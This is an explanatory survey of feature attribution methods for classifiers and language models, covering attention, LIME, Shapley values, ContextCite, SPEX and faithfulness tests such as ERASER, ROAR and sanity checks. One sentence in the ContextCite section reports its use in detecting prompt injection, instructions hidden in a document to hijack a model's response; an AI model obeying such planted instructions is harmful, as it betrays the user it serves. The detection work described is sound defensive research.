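### Attention weights

Many language networks use an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight that determines how much of its vector passes into the next step of the computation. These weights look like attributions, and researchers often displayed them as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights were frequently uncorrelated with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on how explanation is defined. They proposed four tests that take the rest of the model into account, and found that the alternative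 weights did badly on one of them, so the earlier result did not rule attention out. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants the importance of each input word would use attention when other methods are designed to measure it. This seems the most useful contribution to the dispute, especially since a word can also influence the output without going through attention, as Sundararajan and colleagues had pointed out. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) says the debate is unlikely to end soon.

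### Different questions, different scores

| Method | "not" | "bad" | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 0.6 | 0.4 | How far does the output fall if only this word goes? |
| LIME | 0.46 | 0.26 | What does this word add, on average, in copies close to the original? |
| Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.05 | What is this word's share of the change from 0.5 to 0.8, averaged over all orders of arrival? |
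| Integrated gradients | depends on the network | depends on the network | How much of the change comes from this word as all the words fade in together from the baseline? |

The four probabilities in the example aren't enough to calculate the integrated gradients, which also depend on how the network's output changes as each word's vector is gradually introduced. If the output were 0.5 − 0.1u − 0.3v + 0.7uv, with u and v rising from 0 to 1 as "not" and "bad" are introduced, the scores would again be 0.25 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad". A network with the same four probabilities but different outputs in between could give different scores with the same sum.

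### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often practitioners see attribution methods disagree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees judged disagreement by which features came top, in what order, and with what sign. They did not compare the sizes of the scores, which 24 of the 25 thought weren't comparable across methods. One recalled an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial of a loan and another in which it counted against denial.

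Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the k features with the largest scores in two explanations:

- Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k features that both explanations share.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

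The other two measures compare the order of any set of features the user cares about, one by rank correlation and the other by the fraction of pairs in the same order. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values agree perfectly on "not bad" by all six measures, because each method gives both words positive scores and ranks "not" above "bad". The measures therefore ignore differences like those in the table above, and the disagreements they do detect are more serious.

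Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients. On COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants when explaining a neural network. KernelSHAP ran on all 128 subsets of the seven features, so its scores contained no sampling noise. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with twenty features. It was severe on news text, where rank agreement and signed rank agreement for the top 11 words were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, meaning that fewer than one word in ten had the same position in both lists. LIME and KernelSHAP used only 500 altered copies of each text, a tenth of LIME's default. Krishna and colleagues found that more copies barely changed the scores, but some of the disagreement on text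 could still be noise.

On images, how closely the methods agreed depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments, such as an object's outline, and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

In the last part of the study, which examined how people choose between explanations, another 25 participants from universities and companies each compared five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. They saw at least some disagreement in nearly all the pairs, but Krishna and colleagues had picked the pairs to cover various levels of agreement, so this is weak evidence of how common disagreement is. Participants favoured KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time and gradient × input, the plain gradient multiplied by the feature's value,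 7.0 per cent. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently its paper had appeared. Another 32 per cent were that one explanation matched intuition better, and 23 per cent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. Choosing by intuition is the most worrying habit, because it favours plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful.

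*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree more about it. This may be useful to someone building a new model, but it cannot show which explanation of an existing model was right, and methods that agree can still all be wrong.

### What changes with a large language model

A film-review classifier takes perhaps a hundred words as input and returns one number, while a chat model may take several articles and generate a paragraph in reply. These differences create four difficulties for attribution.

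When an input has thousands of words, nobody can try every combination of them or read a score for each one, so attribution methods often score whole sentences or documents.

A language model's output is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so there is no single probability to explain. The usual solution is to measure how likely the model would be to write exactly its original response from an altered input. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each given the tokens before it. It depends on wording as well as meaning, so it would fall even if deleting part of the input only led the model to give the same answer in different words.

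The weights of many models are secret, so people outside the company that developed the model can't use its gradients or attention. LIME, occlusion and KernelSHAP still work in principle, but they need a numerical output to explain, and a service that returns only text doesn't provide the probability of a chosen response.

Each query also takes a lot of compute, so LIME's default of 5,000 copies is hard to justify for one answer. Asking the model for its reasons takes only one query, but those reasons may not be faithful.

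### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME's approach to a model that answers a question from supplied documents, in order to find the sentences that caused the model to write a given statement. A citation that the model writes itself is usually meant to point to a source that supports the statement. A sentence can cause a statement without supporting it, as when the model misreads the sentence. The misread sentence should then get a high score, even though nothing in the documents supports the statement. If the model answered from what it learned in training, no sentence should get a high score.

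The method works as follows:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Delete a random subset of the sentences, with every subset equally likely, and record the probability p that the model assigns to its original response. Repeat this for a few dozen subsets.
3. Convert each probability to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, because a linear model could otherwise predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.
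4. Fit a linear surrogate with Lasso, and use its coefficients as the scores.

To explain one statement in a longer response, ContextCite uses the probability of that statement given the response up to that point. Unlike LIME, it gives all the copies equal weight, so its scores measure what a sentence contributes when about half of the other sentences are missing.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and 32 altered copies of the text were enough to fit the surrogate. Ordinary regression could not determine 98 coefficients from 32 observations. Lasso can if most of the coefficients are zero, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement typically depends on only a few sentences. In this case two sentences mattered, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each alone, so a linear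 surrogate lost little accuracy.

ContextCite was tested on news summaries and two sets of questions, using two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One measure was how far the log-probability of a statement fell when the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences were deleted. The other was whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of random deletions. With only 32 copies of the text, each missing random sentences, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and occlusion. Occlusion finds the best single sentence to delete by definition, but it needs a query for every sentence. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a user can't rely on it for a new model. Both measures delete sentences, as ContextCite itself does, which gives it an advantage over methods that don't.

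The practical uses are more persuasive. Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it was given only the top-scoring sentences instead of the whole text, and its answers improved when it answered again from those sentences alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document to hijack the model's response. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time.

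### SPEX and ProxySPEX

A linear surrogate over sentences misses interactions between them, just as LIME's misses interactions between words. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *SPEX* with "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods that score single words mark both "never" and "fails" as positive. Their method, also called SPEX, scores groups of features as well as single ones.

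It describes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each group. For "not bad", let s be 1 if "not" is present and −1 if it is absent, and let t do the same for "bad". Then

f = 0.475 + 0.125·s + 0.025·t + 0.175·s·t

reproduces all four probabilities exactly. The largest coefficient after the constant belongs to the pair, which is the interaction that every single-word score hides. Doubling the two single-word coefficients gives 0.25 and 0.05, the Shapley values again, although with more than two features the conversion is less simple. This way of writing a function is its Fourier transform.

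The important groups are hard to find because there are so many candidates. With 100 features, there are about 79 million groups of up to five, and older methods that score every group become impractical at around 20 features. SPEX assumes that only a few groups matter. It masks words in patterns chosen so that each measurement adds together the coefficients of many groups. Since most coefficients are close to zero, many of these sums contain just one large coefficient. Shifting the pattern either flips the sign of that coefficient or leaves it unchanged, depending on which features are in the group, and the sequence of flips identifies the group's members. Noise can corrupt some of the flips, so SPEX builds the patterns from an error-correcting code, like those used to recover messages sent over a noisy line.

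The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so an input with 1,000 features needs only about 50% more queries than one with 100. But even 100 features require about 20,000 queries, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), whereas ContextCite used 32 for 98 sentences.

In return, the surrogate fits better. Kang and colleagues measured the fit by R², which is 1 if the surrogate predicts the output for every masked copy and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. On long inputs from three datasets, SPEX improved on methods that score single features by up to about 20 per cent. For one question about 128 sentences, the group of three that SPEX ranked most important was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

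SHAP had an R² below zero in these tests, but this is less of a problem than it sounds, because Shapley values aren't meant to predict the classifier's output when only some of the words are present. They divide up the change in output between the empty review and the full one, and they do that correctly. In the "not bad" example, adding the Shapley value for "not" to 0.5 predicts 0.75 for the copy with only that word, where the classifier returns 0.4, and the overall R² is −0.31. Even the best linear surrogate reaches only 0.35 here, because the interaction between the two words accounts for the other 65 per cent of the variation.

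SPEX also works on some closed models. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model had to answer "true" or "false" to "You should not pull the lever", and it answered "false" 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP gave both occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle, in which pulling the lever saves the five. This guess is reasonable and more specific than any that could be drawn from SHAP's scores, but it is a human interpretation of the four words, and they did not test it with further variants.

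ProxySPEX needs fewer queries because it exploits another regularity. Butler and colleagues found that when a large group of features matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. For the most important groups, more than 80 per cent of the subgroups with one feature fewer were also among the most important. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, are good at learning functions with this structure. ProxySPEX therefore masks random subsets of the input, trains the trees to predict the language model's output and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees without further queries. About 200 coefficients are enough to preserve the fit.

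It matched SPEX with roughly a tenth of the queries. On four datasets it predicted the output about 15 to 25 per cent better than Lasso on single features, which is close to what ContextCite does. Lasso's fit stopped improving as the number of queries grew, as one would expect if it was missing interactions between features. Total computing time fell less than the number of queries did, by a factor of about three for a small sentiment classifier and five for a larger image-and-text model. The trees do badly when a large group of features matters but its subgroups don't, and the explanation is unfaithful if the tree model is.

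*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) assesses SPEX and its successor, which requires less computation. It counts working on any model as a strength, but notes that the tests cover only a few datasets. It also questions the comparison with human annotators, because they marked relevant passages without grouping them, whereas SPEX outputs combinations. Agreement on which sentences matter does not show that the model combined them as SPEX describes.

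Both research teams acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than single scores. A list of two hundred signed coefficients, each for a different group of words, may predict a model's output very well, but few people could tell from it why the model gave its answer.

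## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Ribeiro and colleagues could check LIME's attributions against the right answer because they tested it on small models whose features they knew, but nobody has a list of the features that a large network uses. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. They delete the features with the highest scores, retrain the model without them, scramble the model's weights, or plant a feature that they know the model will use.

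### Deleting the top-scoring words

If a model relied on a word, deleting that word should change its prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built two measures on this idea for a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had highlighted the evidence for each label. Suppose an explanation picks out a set of words r from an input x. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

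sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

where f is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full input. Comprehensiveness should be large, because the model should lose confidence once the important words are gone. Sufficiency should be small, because the important words should support nearly the same prediction by themselves. (The name is confusing, since a *low* sufficiency score means that the words are sufficient.) The formulas work for any explanation that picks out words, including a list that a chat model writes about its own answer.

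In "The film was not bad", occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all score "not" highest, at 0.6, 0.46 and 0.25 respectively. As before, only "not" and "bad" count as features, and the rest of the sentence stays. Deleting "not" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.8 to 0.2, so its comprehensiveness is 0.6. Keeping "not" and deleting "bad" gives a probability of 0.4, so its sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. All three methods get the same values on both measures despite their different scores for "not". Both measures use only the order of the scores, so neither can be used to check whether the sizes are right.

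Comprehensiveness can also rank a worse explanation above a better one. An explanation that marks both "not" and "bad" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is only 0.3, because the classifier returns 0.5 when both words are removed. An explanation that marks only "not" has a comprehensiveness of 0.6, although it omits half of the phrase that makes the review positive.

Deleting "the important words" also requires a cut-off for the list of scores. DeYoung and colleagues suggest either taking as many words as the human annotators marked on average in that dataset, or deleting the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words in turn and averaging the results. They used the averages to compare LIME, gradients and attention weights with random scores. The random scores are a necessary baseline because some models lose confidence whichever words are deleted.

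| Scores from | Comprehensiveness, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Comprehensiveness, e-SNLI | Sufficiency, e-SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME did best on both measures on six of the seven datasets. Attention agreed best with the human highlights on five datasets but had lower comprehensiveness than LIME and gradients on all seven. This fits the suspicion that attention weights are more plausible than faithful. On e-SNLI, the words with the most attention were less sufficient than words chosen at random.

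The exception to LIME's lead was a dataset of medical trial reports, with nearly 5,000 tokens per document. Gradients scored 0.046 for comprehensiveness there, while LIME scored only 0.006, barely above random. The model was also poor at the task, and DeYoung and colleagues observed that the methods differ little when the model performs badly. A comprehensiveness score of 0.05 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the model performs. They don't claim that these are the best measures, and they describe how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

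### Unnatural inputs and retraining

The usual objection to deletion tests is that they give the model inputs unlike anything in its training data. The prediction may change because the input is strange rather than because a particular word was deleted.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, had 76.68 per cent accuracy on the ImageNet collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But a new network, trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information was still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

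In the ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) test, the researcher uses the attribution method to score the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top-scoring fraction in each with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the scores, because the replaced pixels carried more of the information.

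Hooker and colleagues showed the benefit of retraining on a small artificial dataset with 16 features, of which four were informative. They deliberately ranked the 12 useless features as most important, then removed features in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all the useless features, 75 per cent of the total, were gone and informative ones began to be removed.

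In ROAR tests on three large photograph collections, the well-known methods of plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) all did worse than random scores at every level of removal from 10 to 90 per cent. They also did no better than an edge detector, which does not use the network. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from noisy copies of the image, also did worse than random scores. Two of its variants did far better. One averages the squares of those scores, and the other takes their variance.

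Retraining answers the objection about unnatural inputs, but it replaces the model under study. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR therefore measures whether a method finds the key features of the *dataset* more than those of the original model. Hooker and colleagues accept that the new network is different, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is ambiguous. The pixels may have been useless, or the image may contain the same information elsewhere, just as the review that called a film "extraordinarily horrendous" stayed negative without that phrase. The new network can also pick up clues that the original never had, such as the positions of the missing pixels (*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, 2019). If a method erased exactly the outline of a bird,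 the new network could still recognize the bird from the shape of the hole.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more serious fault in ROAR when they blurred the map of scores before running the test. Blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so the blurred map can't contain more information about the model than the original. Yet blurring improved the average result in 76 of 81 ROAR comparisons across datasets, methods and levels of removal, and in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant designed to remove some of ROAR's biases.

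The reason seems to be the shape of the erased area. When Song and colleagues erased half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, retrained networks still reached 71 per cent accuracy. When they erased half as one random rectangle, accuracy was 28 per cent. Neither erasure depends on the model. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, whereas a rectangle can hide a bird's whole head. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed pixels spread over the image, so the shape of the gaps may partly explain why those two methods won.

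Song and colleagues also prove that the problem isn't limited to images. Suppose each input is two random bits, and the label always equals the first. One model relies on the first bit, and another, badly trained, relies on the second. A truthful attribution for the second model names the second bit, but it scores poorly on ROAR because the first bit still gives the label after the second is removed. A rule that always names the first bit gets the best possible score for both models without examining either.

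ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Nobody will do this for a large language model, and outsiders can't do it for one whose weights are secret. An alternative that takes less computation is to keep the original model and compare each method with random deletions, since those also produce unnatural inputs. This helps, but two deletions of the same size can do different amounts of damage, as the rectangle and the scattered pixels show.

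### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways on image networks. First, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output layer down, and compared the new map of scores with the original. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If its explanations look like those of a properly trained network, they can't depend on the relation between images and labels that the properly trained network learned.

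Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM scores coarse regions of the image using the gradient near the end of the network. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with GradCAM. The maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. A developer using such a map to debug a network would see a crisp outline of a bird whether or not the network worked.

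For integrated gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. The signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird remained visible and the ranking by absolute size stayed similar. The formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its distance from the baseline, so a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline. A handwritten digit on a black background will therefore show up as a digit whatever the network's weights are. Someone judging the map by eye could mistake it for a sensible explanation even if the weights were random.

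Later experiments qualify these failures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. Its experiments used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test, so it gave no reason to prefer either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports results closer to the original findings. In its experiments, the maps from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, changed when the weights were randomized.

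Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the test requires only that the scores change. LIME computes its scores from the model's outputs, so they should change when the outputs do. But LIME's scores for an image can also change when only the random seed changes, and a method this unstable could pass even if its scores were wrong for both networks.

### Planting a shortcut

The most direct test is to make a model rely on a particular feature and then see whether the attribution finds it. A researcher might add a meaningless word to the training reviews, always with the label "positive", check that the trained classifier relies on the word, and count how often each method ranks it first. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposes such a protocol for text classifiers and applies it to the four most popular attribution methods, each in several configurations. Configurations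 that earlier work had judged inferior sometimes found the planted features better than the recommended ones did. Settings that do best on another test may therefore be the wrong ones for debugging.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, planted rules in the instructions instead of the training data. He used decision models, a new kind of small language model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing any text. The instructions told the model to label a routine hospital note "immediate" if it contained a code word such as "velvet". Other rules required either of two code words, any one of three, or both of two. Delaunay counted only the cases in which the model obeyed, which matters because the smallest model obeyed about a third of the time. The table gives the share of the planted words that each method put at the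 top of its list.

| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One code word | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Either of two | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Any of three | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 | 0.405 |
| Both of two | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.231 |

Leave-one-out again misses duplicated evidence, since deleting "velvet" changes nothing while "cobalt" remains. LIME probably fails because nearly all the copies it weights heavily still contain at least one code word. KernelSHAP also gives heavy weight to nearly empty copies, in which the presence of a single code word determines the model's output.

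This is a good reason to prefer KernelSHAP when the same evidence appears more than once in a text, as it often does in real texts. However, each row is based on only 22 to 28 evaluations, and a planted word is easy to find. It changes the output abruptly and is unrelated to the rest of the text, whereas a model's own shortcuts may be spread thinly over many words. A method that finds planted words may therefore still miss these fainter shortcuts, though missing a planted word is a clear failure.

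### Do deletion tests favour deletion methods?

A single word's comprehensiveness is the same number as its occlusion score, so occlusion can't lose a test that deletes only one word.

LIME and KernelSHAP have the same milder advantage that ContextCite had in its own tests, because they also learn from inputs with parts deleted, while gradients and attention never use such inputs. LIME led on six of the seven ERASER datasets, but the results can't show whether LIME is more faithful or its method only resembles the test.

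The resemblance does no harm if the user cares about deletion itself. A doctor may want to know whether the model would still have predicted flu without the sneezing, and comprehensiveness is a fair test of how well a method predicts the effects of such deletions. But people usually draw a broader conclusion from a good comprehensiveness score, that the method found what the model relied on, and this argument doesn't support that conclusion.

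The other reply is that a method built on deletion can still score poorly on a deletion test. Delaunay also ran deletion tests, removing up to half of the words at once. Leave-one-out is the method most like comprehensiveness, but it had the lowest comprehensiveness of the four real methods on every task, because the effects of deleting single words are a poor guide to the effect of deleting many together. The circularity is therefore only partial, but it is still wise to add a test that doesn't score methods by deletion. LIME did well on ERASER, yet in the tests with planted rules it found little more than half of the code words when any one of three was enough to satisfy the rule.

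### The 2026 audit of small decision models

Decision models suit LIME and SHAP better than chat models do, because each query is fast and returns the probability these methods need. On the faster models, Delaunay could compute an explanation from 512 altered copies in about one to three seconds.

His main comparison used 100 inputs and Tev1-0.8B, the smallest of the five models he studied. Some inputs came from e-SNLI, and others were artificial emergency-room notes that the model had to sort by urgency. He compared leave-one-out, LIME, KernelSHAP and random scores with his own method, S1-SHAP. S1-SHAP is KernelSHAP applied to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of the probability p, an option that the original SHAP paper already allowed.

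The argument for using log-odds is that probabilities hardly change near 0 and 1. In Delaunay's illustration, a note contains two alarming symptoms, either of which would be enough for an urgent label. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a substantial loss of evidence, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943.

He measured comprehensiveness on both scales. He also tried two ways of removing words, either deleting them or putting a placeholder symbol in their place. These are the results for the three-way choice of urgency:

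| Method | Words deleted, probability | Words deleted, log-odds | Placeholder, probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.464 | 2.811 | 0.406 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.453 | 2.868 | 0.426 |
| S1-SHAP (Delaunay's own) | 0.446 | 2.811 | 0.400 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.433 | 2.557 | 0.385 |
| Random | 0.056 | 0.354 | 0.111 |

LIME comes first in the first column and KernelSHAP in the other two. On the three-way e-SNLI task, S1-SHAP came first in all three columns, but in probability it led LIME by only 0.664 to 0.663. When Delaunay used the placeholder on this task, KernelSHAP overtook LIME for second place. On the yes/no version of e-SNLI, S1-SHAP scored 0.497, well behind LIME at 0.569 and KernelSHAP at 0.563. Every method beat random scores by a wide margin, but with 100 inputs, gaps of a hundredth or so are too small to justify choosing between LIME and the two versions of SHAP.

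The scale also affected the statistical comparison between the two versions of SHAP. Across four models, S1-SHAP had significantly higher comprehensiveness than KernelSHAP when measured in log-odds (adjusted p = 0.004), but there was no detectable difference when measured in probability (p = 0.61). This is another example of the circularity problem, since a method fitted to log-odds should do well on a test scored in log-odds.

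Log-odds had a clearer advantage in a separate test that scored pairs of words to recover the planted rule itself. When any one of three code words was enough to satisfy the rule, pair scores computed from log-odds recovered it in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 57 per cent for those computed from probabilities. When the rule required both words, probabilities did slightly better, at 100 per cent compared with 92 per cent for log-odds.

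The placeholder also lowered the comprehensiveness of every real method on all four tasks. Delaunay attributes this to the model never having seen the symbol in training. But it raised the comprehensiveness of random scores, from 0.195 to 0.297 on three-way e-SNLI. Replacing unimportant words with the symbol evidently disturbs the model more than deleting them does, so part of any score measured this way comes from the symbol itself. Deletion seems the better choice for these models, though it has the same problem to some extent.

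In Delaunay's figures for e-SNLI, leave-one-out had better sufficiency than LIME and S1-SHAP on both versions of the task. This contradicts his statement that LIME and both versions of SHAP consistently beat leave-one-out on sufficiency as well as comprehensiveness.

Leave-one-out also did best when Delaunay checked the attributions against the sentences in the emergency notes that described real warning signs. In notes that the model classified correctly, 55 to 56 per cent of the words that leave-one-out ranked highest were in those sentences, compared with 50 to 52 per cent for LIME, 48 to 49 per cent for the two versions of SHAP and about 33 per cent for random scores. He suggests that most notes have only one or two warning signs, so deleting a key medical term has a direct effect, while Shapley values spread the credit over the words around it. But he wrote the notes himself and knows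 only which sentences should matter. The model, Tev1-0.8B, chose the right level of urgency for only 64 per cent of the notes, so even when it was right it may have been relying on something other than the warning signs.

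## What attribution scores cannot establish

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the explanation gives the applicant's income a score of +0.2. The applicant may conclude that a higher income would have helped. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, this kind of conclusion can be no more reliable than a guess, even if the software calculates every score exactly.

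### A one-feature example

Suppose a model has a single numerical feature x and outputs f(x) = x², and the baseline is a uniform distribution over the values from −1 to 1. The model's average output over the baseline is then 1/3. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete, meaning their scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline. (Integrated gradients normally uses one baseline input, but the user can average the scores over many.) Because x is the only feature, every complete method must give it a score of x² − 1/3.

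| x | Output | Score | Slope of f at x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.48 | −1.8 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 0.577 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 1.8 |

Suppose a model outputs x², its average output is 0.33, and the attribution score for x is the output minus that average. At x = 0.577 the score is 0, but the slope is 1.15, so a small change in x still changes the output. The score is 0.48 at both x = −0.9 and x = 0.9, yet raising x from −0.9 to −0.8 lowers the output from 0.81 to 0.64, while raising it from 0.9 increases the output. These scores are correct, but they measure only how far the output is from average, not how it would change if x changed.

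### The impossibility theorems

Someone who knew the model was a parabola could allow for all this. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who has only the scores and wants to choose between two hypotheses about the model near the input, such as "raising x slightly raises the output" and "raising x slightly lowers it". The user may apply any rule to the scores, including one that involves chance.

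The rule is judged by its sensitivity, the probability that it answers "raises" when that is true, and its specificity, the probability that it answers "lowers" when that is true. Each is measured on the model where the rule does worst. A user who ignores the scores and answers "raises" 70 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, and the two always add up to 1 for pure guessing. The main theorem is that if a method is complete and linear, no rule based on its scores can get the sum above 1.

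Two models can have the same attribution score for an input but respond in opposite directions when that input increases. Suppose one model is f(x) = x, and the other is g(x) = 1 + 3x when x is below 0 and 1 − x otherwise. Both return 0.5 at x = 0.5 and average 0 over the same baseline as before, so a complete method gives x a score of 0.5 in each case. But raising x to 0.6 raises f to 0.6 and lowers g to 0.4. A rule that answers "raises" with probability p when the score is 0.5 is right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p, so its average accuracy across the two models is 50% for any p.

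The argument extends to models with many features because SHAP and integrated gradients are linear, meaning that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. When a model adds up one function for each feature, both methods therefore score each function separately, and the trick with f and g works on any of them.

The first of the proof's two assumptions is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include pairs like f and g, which behave differently near the input but have the same scores because of how they differ elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, and a standard network needs only two hidden units to compute g. Linear models don't meet it, because their slope is the same everywhere. If a feature in a linear model has a positive score and a value above its average, its slope must be positive.

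The other assumption is that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. If every baseline value were within 0.1 of x, there would be none outside the neighbourhood at which to adjust the model.

The theorem concerns the worst case. Many real models give higher scores for higher incomes throughout the range, and for those models the applicant's reading of +0.2 may be correct. But the attribution scores don't show whether the applicant's model is one of them.

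*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that a complete method cannot also give zero to every feature that has no effect within some fixed distance of the input. In the earlier example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, a purely local method must return 0 on the flat part, while a complete method with its baseline at x = 0 must return 1. Both answers are correct, but only 0 is useful for predicting the effect of a small change.

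The theorems assume numerical features that vary continuously, whereas a word is either present or absent, but something similar happens with words. In "The film was not bad", the Shapley value of "bad" is 0.05. If the classifier returned 0.7 instead of 0.5 for "The film was", a text the reader didn't ask about, and its other three outputs stayed the same, the Shapley value of "bad" would become −0.05, even though deleting "bad" from the full review would still lower the probability of "positive" from 0.8 to 0.4.

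### Experiments and the alternative of querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three common uses of attribution: describing how a model behaves near an input, finding out what a person could change to get a better decision (recourse), and checking for spurious features, such as the snow behind the husky. A developer can't conclude from a score near zero that the classifier ignores the snow, because the score at x = 0.577 is also zero even though the output depends on x.

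They also compared methods on neural networks trained on eight datasets, and SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing. These experiments matter because a worst-case theorem does not rule out that ordinary trained networks are better behaved than g.

If the user cares only about infinitesimally small changes, the gradient is reliable by definition. SHAP and integrated gradients can still fail for such changes, as they do at x = 0.577.

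The theorems don't cover LIME, whose scores need not add up to the model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues class it with methods that approximate the model locally, which fail in a different way. A linear surrogate fitted to x² in a narrow band around 0.577 has a slope of 1.15, which is right for small changes from that point. Fitted with equal weight to the whole range from −1 to 1, it has a slope of 0. How useful the surrogate is depends on whether the width of the fitted range matches the size of the change the user has in mind.

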